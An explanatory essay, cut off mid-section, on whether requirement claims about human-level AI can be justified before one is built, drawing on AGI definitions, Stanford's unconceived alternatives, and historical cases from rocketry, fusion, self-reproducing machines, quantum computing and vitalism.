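# Can we know what human-level AI requires before anyone has built it?

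## What does it mean to say that human-level AI requires something?

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a machine that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Researchers have wanted to build one since the 1950s and have disagreed for about as long over what it would take. Some hold that the machine would need a body, so that it could sense and act. Others have said it would need symbols and rules, a world model (internal information that a system uses to predict how its surroundings will change when it acts), or an idea that nobody has had yet. Still others think that only computing power is missing. Many of these people are very sure of their answer, although no machine exists that all of them would accept as an example of human-level AI.

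A *requirement claim* is a claim that nobody can build human-level AI, or build it by a given route, without a certain feature, resource or discovery. People who think that only computing power is missing make one such claim and deny the rest. Whether anyone could have good grounds for a requirement claim depends first on what they mean by "human-level AI" and "requires", and both terms are harder to define than they seem.

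### Requirements that come with the definition

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* A later proposal, the coffee test, requires a machine to make a pot of coffee in a stranger's home. A machine without some kind of arm would meet neither standard, however well it thinks, and we can know that without studying minds. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical abilities once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an Internet connection.

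Hendrycks, Song and colleagues give the most detailed definition of this newer sort in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. To measure this, they take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the score, and 100 percent means AGI. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors and actuators.

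So this definition does not require a body, but its ten required abilities include storing new long-term memories, reacting quickly to a signal and keeping a musical beat. "Human-level AI must be able to keep a beat" is therefore true by definition, and no experiment could overturn it. A deaf professor would score below 100 percent, which suggests that a list of what educated adults can typically do is longer than a list of what general intelligence needs.

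Pfeifer and Gomez take the rival view from robotics, writing in *Interacting with the real world* that "true intelligence always requires" interaction with a real physical and social environment. They call "intelligence requires a body" the trivial meaning of embodiment. The richer meaning is that a body's shape and materials do part of the work that a controller would otherwise have to do. But one of their design principles is to conceive of all intelligent behaviour, including memory, as a coordination of sensing and moving. Accepting that principle already commits someone to a body, while Hendrycks and colleagues set the body aside from the start. The two groups could therefore agree on every fact about robots and brains and still give opposite answers about whether human-level AI requires a body.

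Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, argues that there is no general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other. Her objection applies mostly to the view that intelligence is a single quantity. It doesn't rule out defining human-level AI by the range of work that people can do, which is why this report prefers that kind of definition.

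### Four things that "requires" can mean

With human-level AI defined, it is still unclear what "requires" means. A much simpler machine, whose workings nobody disputes, helps clarify this. Suppose someone wants a machine to add two ten-digit numbers (from 0 to 9,999,999,999, with leading zeros allowed), and three advisers each tell them what it will need.

The first adviser says gears. This is false, since pocket calculators have none.

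The second is that the machine must carry from digit to digit, as a schoolchild does when adding 7 and 5, writing 2 and carrying 1. There are at least two ways to add without carrying, even though it sounds like part of addition itself. One is to use a lookup table with an entry for every possible pair of numbers. The machine finds the pair and reads out the stored sum. The table needs 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^20 entries, and at 35 bits an entry it would fill more than 400 million one-terabyte drives.

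The other way to add without carrying needs only small tables. It represents every number by its remainders on division by a few numbers, no two of which share a common factor, say 3, 5 and 7. Then 38 becomes (2, 3, 3) and 46 becomes (1, 1, 4). Adding each position separately and dropping multiples of 3, 5 and 7 respectively gives (0, 4, 0). The only number below 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 that leaves those remainders is 84, the right answer. No position passes anything to another. For ten-digit numbers the first eleven primes (2 to 31) are enough, because their product is about 200 billion and the largest possible sum is just under 20 billion. The method then needs eleven addition tables with 3,358 entries between them. However, the usual methods of turning remainders back into decimal digits do involve carrying, so if the buyer insists on decimal digits at both ends, only the absurd table is left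 as the counterexample.

The third adviser says that the machine must be able to give at least as many distinguishable outputs as there are different sums. The sums run from 0 to 19,999,999,998, so it needs at least 19,999,999,999 outputs. A machine with fewer would have to give the same output for two different sums, so it would get at least one wrong. This requirement holds for machines made of brass or silicon and for machines that nobody has imagined, but it doesn't specify what the builder should put inside.

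These cases separate four claims that people make with the same word.

1. The feature is part of the definition. An adding machine must add, and a human-level AI on Minsky's standard must be able to hold a grease gun.
2. Every possible design has the feature, even though the definition does not mention it. Somebody has to show this by a proof or from a law of nature, as the third adviser did by counting.
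3. Builders need the feature if they take one route or have a limited budget. Someone who adds with decimal wheels must carry. Likewise a company that trains its systems on text may need a certain amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a system) which a different design would not. This is a *route-relative requirement*.
4. The feature belongs to the cheapest way that anyone knows. For a maker of office machines in 1900 that was true of gears, and it stopped being true when somebody found a cheaper way.

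People often argue for one of these and then assert another. Pfeifer and Gomez describe a machine that walks down a slope with no motor or controller, because its feet, heels and swinging arms have the right shape and weight. They conclude from such cases that with a suitable body "control will be much cheaper". The cases are good evidence that a suitable body makes control easier, but they don't support "always requires", which is a claim about every possible design.

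The weaker claims are still important. A laboratory deciding what to build next year may want only a true statement about its own route and budget. But it cannot use that statement to tell another laboratory that its plan is impossible.

### Necessary, sufficient, and what one working machine would show

A *necessary condition* for human-level AI is something that every human-level AI must have. A *sufficient condition* is something that is enough to produce one. Someone who says "it needs a body" is proposing a necessary condition, while someone who says "more computing power will do it" is proposing a sufficient one.

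Evidence affects the two kinds of claim differently. A necessity claim covers all designs, including those nobody has built and those nobody has thought of, which philosophers of science call *unconceived alternatives*. For someone who has only ever added in columns, arithmetic with remainders is one. A single working machine without the feature refutes a necessity claim, but no number of working machines with the feature can prove it. The first adviser would still be wrong even if ten thousand geared calculators had been built. One success is enough to support a sufficiency claim, but the claim can be hard to refute if it is vague. Someone who says that more computing power is enough, without giving an amount, can respond to every failure by asking for more.

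Building a human-level AI that everyone accepts would help less than one might hope in settling what human-level AI requires. Imagine that only one adding machine had ever existed, a brass one with gears, a crank, a carry lever and a bell that rings at the end of each sum. Because the machine works, its parts are together sufficient for addition, but that doesn't show which of them addition needs. The owner can remove parts to find out which ones this machine needs. It still adds without the bell, but without the carry lever it gives 2 for 7 plus 5. The finding that it needs the lever is route-relative, and the tables of remainders show that it does not extend to adding machines in general.

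The makers of the first AI agreed to be human-level would be in the same position, but with many more ingredients: a design, training data, computing power and years of adjustments, some of which nobody wrote down. By removing ingredients and seeing what stopped working, they would learn which ones they could have left out and which ones their own design needed.

### What counts as justified

A person is justified in claiming that human-level AI requires something if they have good grounds for believing it to the degree that they state. This standard is lower than proof and more useful, since hardly any such claim comes with a proof. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at 65 percent. That is a forecast and not a requirement claim, but it has the right form because he states how sure he is, so others can ask whether his evidence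 supports that much confidence.

The broader a claim is, the more evidence it takes to be confident in it. In 1900, every adding machine on the market had gears, so an engineer had very good reason to be 95 percent sure that next year's machines would have them too. The same evidence was a poor reason to be 95 percent sure that no adding machine could ever work without gears. The same standard applies to anyone who is 95 percent sure that nothing needed for human-level AI is missing.

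### The dispute over whether it already exists

Some people think that the first human-level AI is already here. In 2026 four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment in *Nature* that by reasonable standards current large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) are artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Erika Johnson's article for the university, they assess general intelligence in LLMs as one would in a person, by looking for increasingly demanding evidence: ordinary conversation, then olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, then revolutionary discoveries. They say LLMs have passed the first two stages and few humans pass the third.

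Much of their case consists of denying requirement claims. General intelligence does not need perfection, or mastery of every task, or a humanlike design. Nor does it need a body, they argue, and they point to Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. (Hawking grew up able to move, so his example bears on whether a mature mind needs a working body and not on whether a mind could develop without one.)

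Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and his co-authors got their result by changing the definition of AGI. The term used to mean flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, they say, and high test scores do not establish that. They add that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons have learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them, but this does not show that pigeons reason abstractly. This is a fair objection to inferring ability directly from a score, but it leaves open whether the process inside an LLM is the wrong one. It also introduces a requirement that Chen and his co-authors never accepted, that the AI have the right kind of inner process.

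By the standard of the well-educated adult, the sceptics had the stronger case in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues, among them Marcus, scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57 percent overall and zero on storing long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sorts definitions of AGI into families, concludes that the systems in that study do not pass, because this standard requires parity across the whole profile of abilities. Newer systems would have to be tested separately.

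After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Huang had been more specific earlier. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he counted AGI as achieved because an AI agent could hypothetically make a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

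Other judgments about whether AGI has arrived also tend to depend on the standard used. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI came with the first LLMs, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire Internet first. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports both views. Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and judges Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" there. In November 2026 Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, after a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that cars still cannot fully drive themselves,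 while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports.

If Chen and his co-authors are right, every claim that human-level AI, in their sense, needs something LLMs lack is false, most obviously the claim that it needs a body. It would not follow that human-level AI needs the ingredients of LLMs. Bach's compact learner, which has read far less than a person, might also be possible, and the brass machine with its bell is a reason not to assume otherwise. The claims of someone who holds to the coffee test would also be unaffected, because they are about a different machine. If Chen and his co-authors are wrong, there is no finished system to use as a counterexample, and both the people who say something is missing and the people who say nothing is have to argue from indirect evidence.

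## Can anyone know what a machine needs before the first one is built?

A sceptic can argue that indirect evidence will never justify a confident answer. The argument is short.

1. A claim that human-level AI requires something, in the strong sense, covers every possible design.
2. Nobody has built a human-level AI that everyone accepts, so nobody can open one up and look.
3. Nobody can list the designs that no one has thought of yet.
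4. So nobody can justifiably be confident of such a claim.

The argument depends mostly on the designs that nobody can list, since even one working system would not show what the others need.

### Designs that nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised this difficulty about scientific theories in a 2006 book. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which philosophers call eliminative inference (Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*). This is reliable only if the right theory was among those considered. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Stanford answered with history, arguing that scientists repeatedly settled on the best theory they had when nobody had yet thought of a later one that fitted the evidence of the day about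 as well.

The difficulty is worse for machines than for theories, because any number of designs can work, while at most one of several conflicting theories can be true. Someone who examines every known approach to AI and finds that each fails without a world model has learned only about those approaches, much as the engineer of 1900 had learned only about adding machines with gears.

Still, Stanford accepts that eliminative inference mostly works in everyday life, where people can think of nearly all the possibilities. A mechanic who has ruled out the battery and the starter motor may well be right to blame the fuel pump. Samuel Ruhmkorff objects in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that it is unclear where Stanford's problem applies. The sceptic about AI needs it to apply to every claim about a machine that nobody has built, which is a much stronger position than Stanford's.

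### Humbali's question

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes a version of the sceptic's complaint. It opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected human-level AI around 2010 because supercomputers would by then match his estimate of the brain's computing power, 10 trillion operations a second. Yudkowsky, who appears as a character, rejects the date but says he is confident that someone who really understood minds could build one at least as powerful as a human mind using less computation than a brain. An invented character, Chris Humbali, asks how he can call Moravec overconfident and then be so confident himself.

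Before Humbali speaks up, Yudkowsky tells Moravec what is wrong with his predicted date. The date depends on how much computing power will be available, how much people will know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need given that knowledge. Moravec could chart only the first, and ignorance of either of the others was enough to make his prediction unreliable. Yudkowsky contrasts it with the rare conclusions people can reach while ignorant of nearly all the details, such as that somebody will eventually build human-level AI. The claim that less computation than a brain uses would be enough also includes no date or design, but Yudkowsky argues for it directly when Humbali challenges it.

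He says several lines of reasoning lead to it. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do billions of things one after another. A machine that takes 1,000 steps in a row can imitate 1,000 slow machines working side by side, but the reverse is not generally true. Precise parts can also imitate noisy ones more efficiently than noisy parts can imitate precise ones. Finally, evolution has had little time to refine human intelligence, and he estimates that the brain's computation uses roughly half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy.

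These reasons make the conclusion likely, but they leave more of a gap than he admits. If a serial machine can imitate a parallel one, it needs roughly as many operations or fewer, but that doesn't settle whether general intelligence is among the tasks where it needs fewer. His claim is about how much computing is needed, whereas the energy figure measures how much energy each unit of computing uses. A pocket calculator from 1975 turned most of its electricity into heat, but that doesn't mean it could have added in fewer steps. To close the gap, he relies on a general judgment that evolution's products are seldom close to optimal.

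Humbali then asks Yudkowsky whether the brain might already be close to the limit, so that a computer would have to simulate every molecule of neurotransmitter. Yudkowsky dismisses this, but takes seriously the possibility that slower chemical changes inside neurons matter more than Moravec thought. When Humbali asks how he can tell a good what-if from a bad one, Yudkowsky answers, "Experience with Reality yelling “Gotcha!” at myself and historical others."

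This appeal to experience is the weakest part of the reply because nobody else can check it. Moravec also had long experience, in robotics and computer vision, and the date he predicted was wrong. Yudkowsky himself, as a teenager in 1999, gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level. Experience may well give some people good judgment, but readers without that experience need another way to tell whose judgment is good.

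His appeal to experience is less useful than his distinction between conclusions we can draw without knowing the details and conclusions we can't. Using that distinction, we can ask which unknown facts would overturn a claim about what a machine needs, and how many such facts there are. For other technologies, we can compare the answers with what happened.

### Rockets

A rocket speeds up by throwing part of its own mass backwards. When a rocket of mass m expels a small mass dm at exhaust speed v, conservation of momentum gives the rest an extra speed of v × dm/m. Adding up these gains, from the full mass at the start to the mass left at the end, gives

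gain in speed = v × ln(starting mass / final mass).

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published this equation in 1903, 54 years before Sputnik reached orbit. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the mass ratio has to be e^(9.4/3), or about 23. Of every 23 tonnes on the launch pad, 22 must be propellant, which leaves one tonne for the tanks, engines and payload.

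If tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as the propellant, 22 tonnes of propellant need 2.2 tonnes of hardware. Only one tonne is available, so a single-stage rocket cannot reach orbit. A two-stage rocket drops its empty lower stage on the way, so each stage has to supply only 4.7 km/s, which takes a mass ratio of 4.8. Under the same assumption about hardware, each stage can carry about 13 percent of its starting mass as cargo. The lower stage's cargo is the entire upper stage, so about 1.7 percent of the launch mass reaches orbit as payload.

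Stages are therefore a route-relative requirement for a rocket to reach orbit. With an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, roughly what hydrogen engines reach, the ratio falls to about 8.5, and the same calculation leaves room for a payload in a single stage, as long as the bulky hydrogen tanks are no heavier in proportion. The equation holds for every rocket, including those with fuels no one had thought of in 1903. It doesn't cover every way of getting to orbit, since a capsule fired from an enormous gun would not have to carry its propellant.

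### Fusion

In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic research laboratory at Harwell, worked out what a fusion reactor would have to achieve. Fusion fuel has to be extremely hot, and it constantly loses heat. For the fuel to keep itself hot, the reactions must supply energy at least as fast as it escapes. In the form that physicists now use for an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy kinds of hydrogen, the condition is

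n × τ ≥ 12T / (R × E).

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, τ is how long the fuel holds its heat, T is the temperature in energy units, R measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature, and E is the energy each reaction leaves in the fuel. At about 170 million degrees, n × τ has to be roughly 2 × 10^20 seconds per cubic metre.

The condition doesn't depend on how the builder holds the fuel in place. A reactor with magnets can use a fuel more than 100,000 times thinner than air and keep it hot for a couple of seconds. A laser can instead squeeze a pellet to many times the density of lead for around a ten-billionth of a second. Nobody had built a laser when Lawson did his calculation, so a survey of the alternatives at the time could not have included the laser route.

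The National Ignition Facility in California took that route. On 5 December 2022 its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Getting more energy out than the lasers put in is different from meeting Lawson's condition. The facility's researchers had already reported that a shot in August 2021 met the condition for ignition, although it released only about 1.4 megajoules for 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Even the 2022 shot was far from what a power station would need, because the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid. Anyone who says that fusion has met its requirements has to specify which machine they mean, much like anyone who says that AGI has arrived.

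Lawson could calculate what the fuel had to do, but not how hard it would be to make it do so. The facility's planners aimed to reach ignition by 2012, and their simulations made that look feasible, but it took about nine years longer.

### Machines that copy themselves

In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. If the machine contains a builder that can make any machine from a written description, it needs a description of itself. If that description has to cover the description too, it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

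Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. First the builder follows it as instructions to make the new machine. Then a separate copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, and a controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Living cells do much the same with their DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, five years after the lecture.

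This prediction is impressive, but people sometimes overstate it. Von Neumann showed that his arrangement was enough for a machine to copy itself, and life turned out to use something like it. He did not show that every self-copying machine must use it. In 1977 Richard Laing described automata that could examine their own structure and build a copy from what they found, with no complete description stored beforehand. So the double use of a description is a requirement for machines that reproduce by carrying a full description of themselves, and a claim that all self-reproduction requires it would have been refuted by an alternative not yet conceived.

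### Quantum computers: how much noise is too much

Quantum computers are the most informative case because researchers made both kinds of claim about what the same machine required. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Qubits are fragile, and small disturbances, called noise, spoil a calculation. According to *Upper Bounds on the Noise Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Computing* (Kempe, Regev and colleagues, 2008), many people dismissed quantum computing as a pipe dream when the first important quantum algorithms appeared, because they expected noise to destroy the calculation. Extending ordinary error correction to qubits seemed nearly impossible until Peter Shor and Andrew Steane found ways to do it in the mid-1990s.

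In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error* (1996), Aharonov and Ben-Or proved that a quantum computer can work reliably with imperfect parts. The builder spreads each qubit's information over a block of qubits, so that a few damaged ones can be repaired using the rest, and alternates short stretches of calculation with rounds of repair. This produces a somewhat more reliable computer, which the builder can protect in the same way again, adding as many layers of protection as needed. If the error rate of the parts is below a fixed threshold, each layer improves reliability, and the gains compound so fast that calculations of any length become possible with a modest increase in qubits and running time. The proof assumes that errors occur at random and mostly independently.

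The relation is easy to see in the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid. Its error rate is roughly proportional to

(p / threshold)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the error rate of the parts and d, the code distance, measures the size of the block. If p is half the threshold, going from d = 3 to 5 to 7 halves the error each time. If p is twice the threshold, each enlargement doubles the error, so adding more qubits makes the machine worse. In 2024 Google Quantum AI and collaborators, in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, reported the favourable case. Each of these enlargements cut the error by a factor of 2.14, and the largest block, with 101 qubits, held its information 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit in it. It was only a memory and did not compute anything, but it confirmed the main idea 28 years after the proof.

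Aharonov and Ben-Or estimated their noise threshold at about one error in a million. An error rate that low was sufficient but not necessary, and they wrote that they hoped their paper would motivate a search for codes with higher thresholds. By 2008, as Kempe and colleagues report, numerical calculations suggested that newer schemes could cope with error rates above 1 percent, ten thousand times higher than the earlier estimate.

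Kempe and colleagues looked for a necessary condition instead. They proved that if noise replaces a qubit entering a two-qubit operation with a random state more than 35.7 percent of the time, the output of a long calculation hardly depends on the input, which makes the computer useless. Noise must not exceed this limit whatever code the designer uses to protect the information, including codes nobody has invented, at least within their model of a quantum circuit, which restricts the operations somewhat and reads the answer from one qubit or a few. *Noise Limits on Fault-Tolerant Fermionic Quantum Computing* (2026) still lists 35.7 percent among the known upper limits.

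In 2008 the best proven scheme tolerated errors of about 0.1 percent, while the error rate proven too high for any design was more than a hundred times greater. Kempe and colleagues say that this left experimenters unsure what accuracy to aim for. The requirement researchers could prove for all designs was much weaker than the one a builder wanted to know.

### Quantum computers: how many qubits

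Estimates of how many qubits a useful quantum computer needs have a very different history. The standard benchmark is factoring a 2048-bit number, which would break a common form of RSA encryption. Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could do this efficiently, but researchers still had to work out how big it would need to be.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lists earlier estimates of the number of qubits needed, including 6.5 billion in 2009, one billion in 2012 and 170 million in 2019. Its own estimate is 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowers that to under one million. It keeps the 2019 paper's hardware assumptions, so the drop came entirely from better methods.

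One of those methods overturned a requirement that experts had believed in. Gidney reports that people widely assumed that factoring an n-bit number takes at least n logical qubits (error-protected qubits, each made of many physical ones), because arithmetic on numbers of that size seemed to need a register that long. A 2048-bit number would therefore need at least 2,048. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher found a way to use fewer. Their method works out a huge number's remainder on division by one small prime after another, and adds an approximate contribution from each remainder to a short running total, so the computer never has to hold the huge number itself. In Gidney's version, the remainders take about 21 qubits and the total takes 33, and the whole calculation never uses more than 1,409 logical qubits.

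Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten "without changing the physical assumptions made by this paper". Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) put the number below 100,000 with the same error rate and speed of operation. It changed the assumption about wiring, letting qubits interact with others that are not their immediate neighbours. Papers on other kinds of hardware then went lower. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms that lasers can move around, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses a superconducting qubit with built-in protection against one type of error.

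| Estimate | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Grid, links to neighbours only | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | The same | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Same error rate and speed, longer links | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Movable atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

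Cain and colleagues also describe versions with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, which would take far longer. A machine with fewer qubits is not always easier to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that each qubit in the design with longer links has to connect to ten others, and that a larger machine with simpler wiring may be more feasible.

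All these numbers are sufficient conditions. Each comes from a design that would work if its assumptions hold, so it shows that factoring takes *at most* that many qubits. When Gidney writes that factoring "requires less than a million noisy qubits", he can only mean that a million would be enough. A reader in 2019 who took the estimate of 20 million qubits as the minimum for breaking the encryption would have been generalizing from one design to all possible designs.

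### The vital force

In the early nineteenth century, many chemists, including Jöns Jacob Berzelius, thought that the compounds typical of living things could form only with the help of a vital force in living things. They had respectable evidence, since all the known examples came from plants and animals, and chemists had failed to make them from minerals. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler produced urea, a compound found in urine, by heating ammonium cyanate, a salt that chemists counted as inorganic. People could still object that he had prepared his ingredients from animal material. Hermann Kolbe's synthesis of acetic acid in 1845, which began with carbon and sulphur, made that objection much harder to defend.

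The chemists had reasoned as Stanford describes. None of the methods they knew could make the compounds, so they concluded that a vital force must be involved. But nobody had explained what this force did to the atoms, so nobody could say why another method wouldn't do the same. "Vital force" was a name for the difference between what organisms and chemists could do, and the claim lasted until chemists got better at making the compounds.

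### What the successful claims had in common

Tsiolkovsky, Lawson, and Kempe and her colleagues each began with an exact statement of what the machine had to do: gain speed by throwing off mass, replace the heat that the fuel loses, or give an output that depends on the input. They then used a theory, rather than a survey of designs, to work out what follows for any machine that does this. Their conclusions therefore cover machines that nobody had conceived. Nobody can list all the possible designs, but the sceptic's argument fails as it stands because a person who can reason about the function doesn't need such a list.

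The theories had also passed tests elsewhere. Physicists had checked the conservation of momentum on colliding balls and recoiling guns long before anyone built a space rocket. They had measured how readily deuterium and tritium react by firing beams of one at the other. Quantum mechanics had held up through eighty years of experiments by 2008. Von Neumann, however, had no tested theory of reproduction in general. He relied on the logic of machines that follow instructions, so his result is weaker evidence about what every self-copying machine needs.

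Yudkowsky's distinction leads to the same conclusion about these cases without appealing to experience. The rocket equation follows from the conservation of momentum, so overturning it would mean overturning that law. The estimate of 20 million qubits would fall if someone found a better algorithm, a denser way to store idle qubits, or a more efficient way to prepare the special states that some operations consume. Gidney credits his reduction to improvements in all three.

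These successes were picked with hindsight. They prove that people can sometimes know what an unbuilt machine needs, but they aren't evidence that people usually do. In each case, people had a theory with a record on other cases, and we can check for both before a machine is built by asking whoever makes the claim.

The requirements for human-level AI are hard to establish this way because "the full range of cognitive work that people can do" describes a function much more loosely than "replace the heat that the fuel loses". Some requirements do follow from it. For example, a system that can hear any ten-digit number and repeat it a minute later must have at least 10^10 possible internal states, by the same kind of counting as for the adding machine's outputs. This holds for every possible design but is almost no help to a builder, because 34 bits of memory are enough to meet it. To show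 that human-level AI needs a body, symbols or a world model, someone would need a theory that links that feature to cognitive work as tightly as momentum links exhaust to speed.

### The same argument against "nothing is missing"

People often use the sceptic's argument against those who say that present AI lacks something, but it applies equally to those who say that it lacks nothing. Anyone who thinks that present methods and more computing power will be enough has to believe that no obstacle along the way will require a new idea, and nobody can list obstacles that haven't been met yet.

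Quantum computing is another example. Engineers at Google had found that a burst of errors struck many qubits at once about every ten seconds, which set a limit below which bigger codes could not reduce the error rate. They redesigned the qubits and got below that limit. Then, as Google Quantum AI and collaborators report, they ran a simpler type of code for hours and found a different kind of burst, about once an hour, whose cause they did not yet understand. The proof that low noise is enough had assumed that errors are mostly independent, but the errors in these bursts were not. No one could have learned about the hourly bursts from the theory, and the engineers could detect them only after they had built a good enough machine.

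So a person who accepts the sceptic's argument cannot conclude that more computing power will probably be enough, on the grounds that nobody can prove anything is missing, or that human-level AI is far off. The strongest form of the argument, that nobody could ever have good grounds for a requirement claim, is also odd because it is itself a claim about all possible grounds, including those no one has thought of. Yudkowsky makes a similar point early in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, when he asks how he could know for sure that valid predictions about new things are impossible.

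The sceptic has a better case for the more modest conclusion that someone who has surveyed only known methods should not be confident about all methods. Such a person can still do what Gidney did and report that they see no way to do something under assumptions they list, so that anyone who wants to prove them wrong knows which assumption to change.

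## When does an analogy show what is needed?

The people who were right about rockets and fusion had a tested theory of what the machine had to do. Nobody has such a theory for human-level AI, so people often compare it with things that already exist. Some say it will need whatever the brain has, and others answer that aeroplanes fly without feathers. Both arguments are analogies, and philosophers have worked out a fair amount about when arguing from analogy is reasonable.

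### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy uses a case we know about, the source, to draw a conclusion about a case we want to know about, the target. The two are alike in some known ways and the source has a further feature, so the arguer concludes that the target probably has it too. The philosopher Thomas Reid used such an argument in 1785 to argue that there might be life on other planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out his argument using a table format that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced in 1966.

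| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Has a moon | Has moons |
| Turns on its axis | Turns on its axis |
| Has gravity | Has gravity |
| Supports life | May support life |

Hesse called the similarities between the columns horizontal relations, and the connections between items in the same column vertical relations. Reid's horizontal relations are all correct, but his argument is weak because he had no vertical relation, that is, no reason to think that turning on an axis or having a moon helps a planet support life. Our Moon also travels around the sun, turns and has gravity, but nothing lives there.

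Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally connected to the further feature in the source, and that the target not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Her first requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Pointed rods attracted laboratory electricity, so he suggested that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to pointed rods, only that they went together.

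The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes a looser version of Hesse's idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires an analogy to meet two conditions. The first is a *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the further feature. This connection can be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. The second is *potential for generalization*, which means there is some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target and no known difference that would break it.

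One of the encyclopedia's examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. We might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, we have to know why the square has the largest area. If two adjacent sides add up to s and differ by d, the area is (s² − d²) / 4, so for a given perimeter, any difference between the sides reduces the area. For the same reason, if a box has an oblong base, a square base of equal area has a shorter perimeter. The walls then need less material for the same height and volume, and we can use the material we save to make the box bigger. We can do this with any face as the base, so the cube is the only box that we can't improve. The guess was good because the same reason applies to boxes, even though boxes and rectangles differ in many ways.

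### Why counting similarities misleads

Some similarities make an analogy worse. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might suggest that there is life on Mars. Mars is freezing today, like Antarctica, but it was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Ancient Mars is the better candidate for life even though it was less like Antarctica, because cold works against life. Similarly, slowing a chip down to the speed of neurons would make it more like a brain but no better at thinking.

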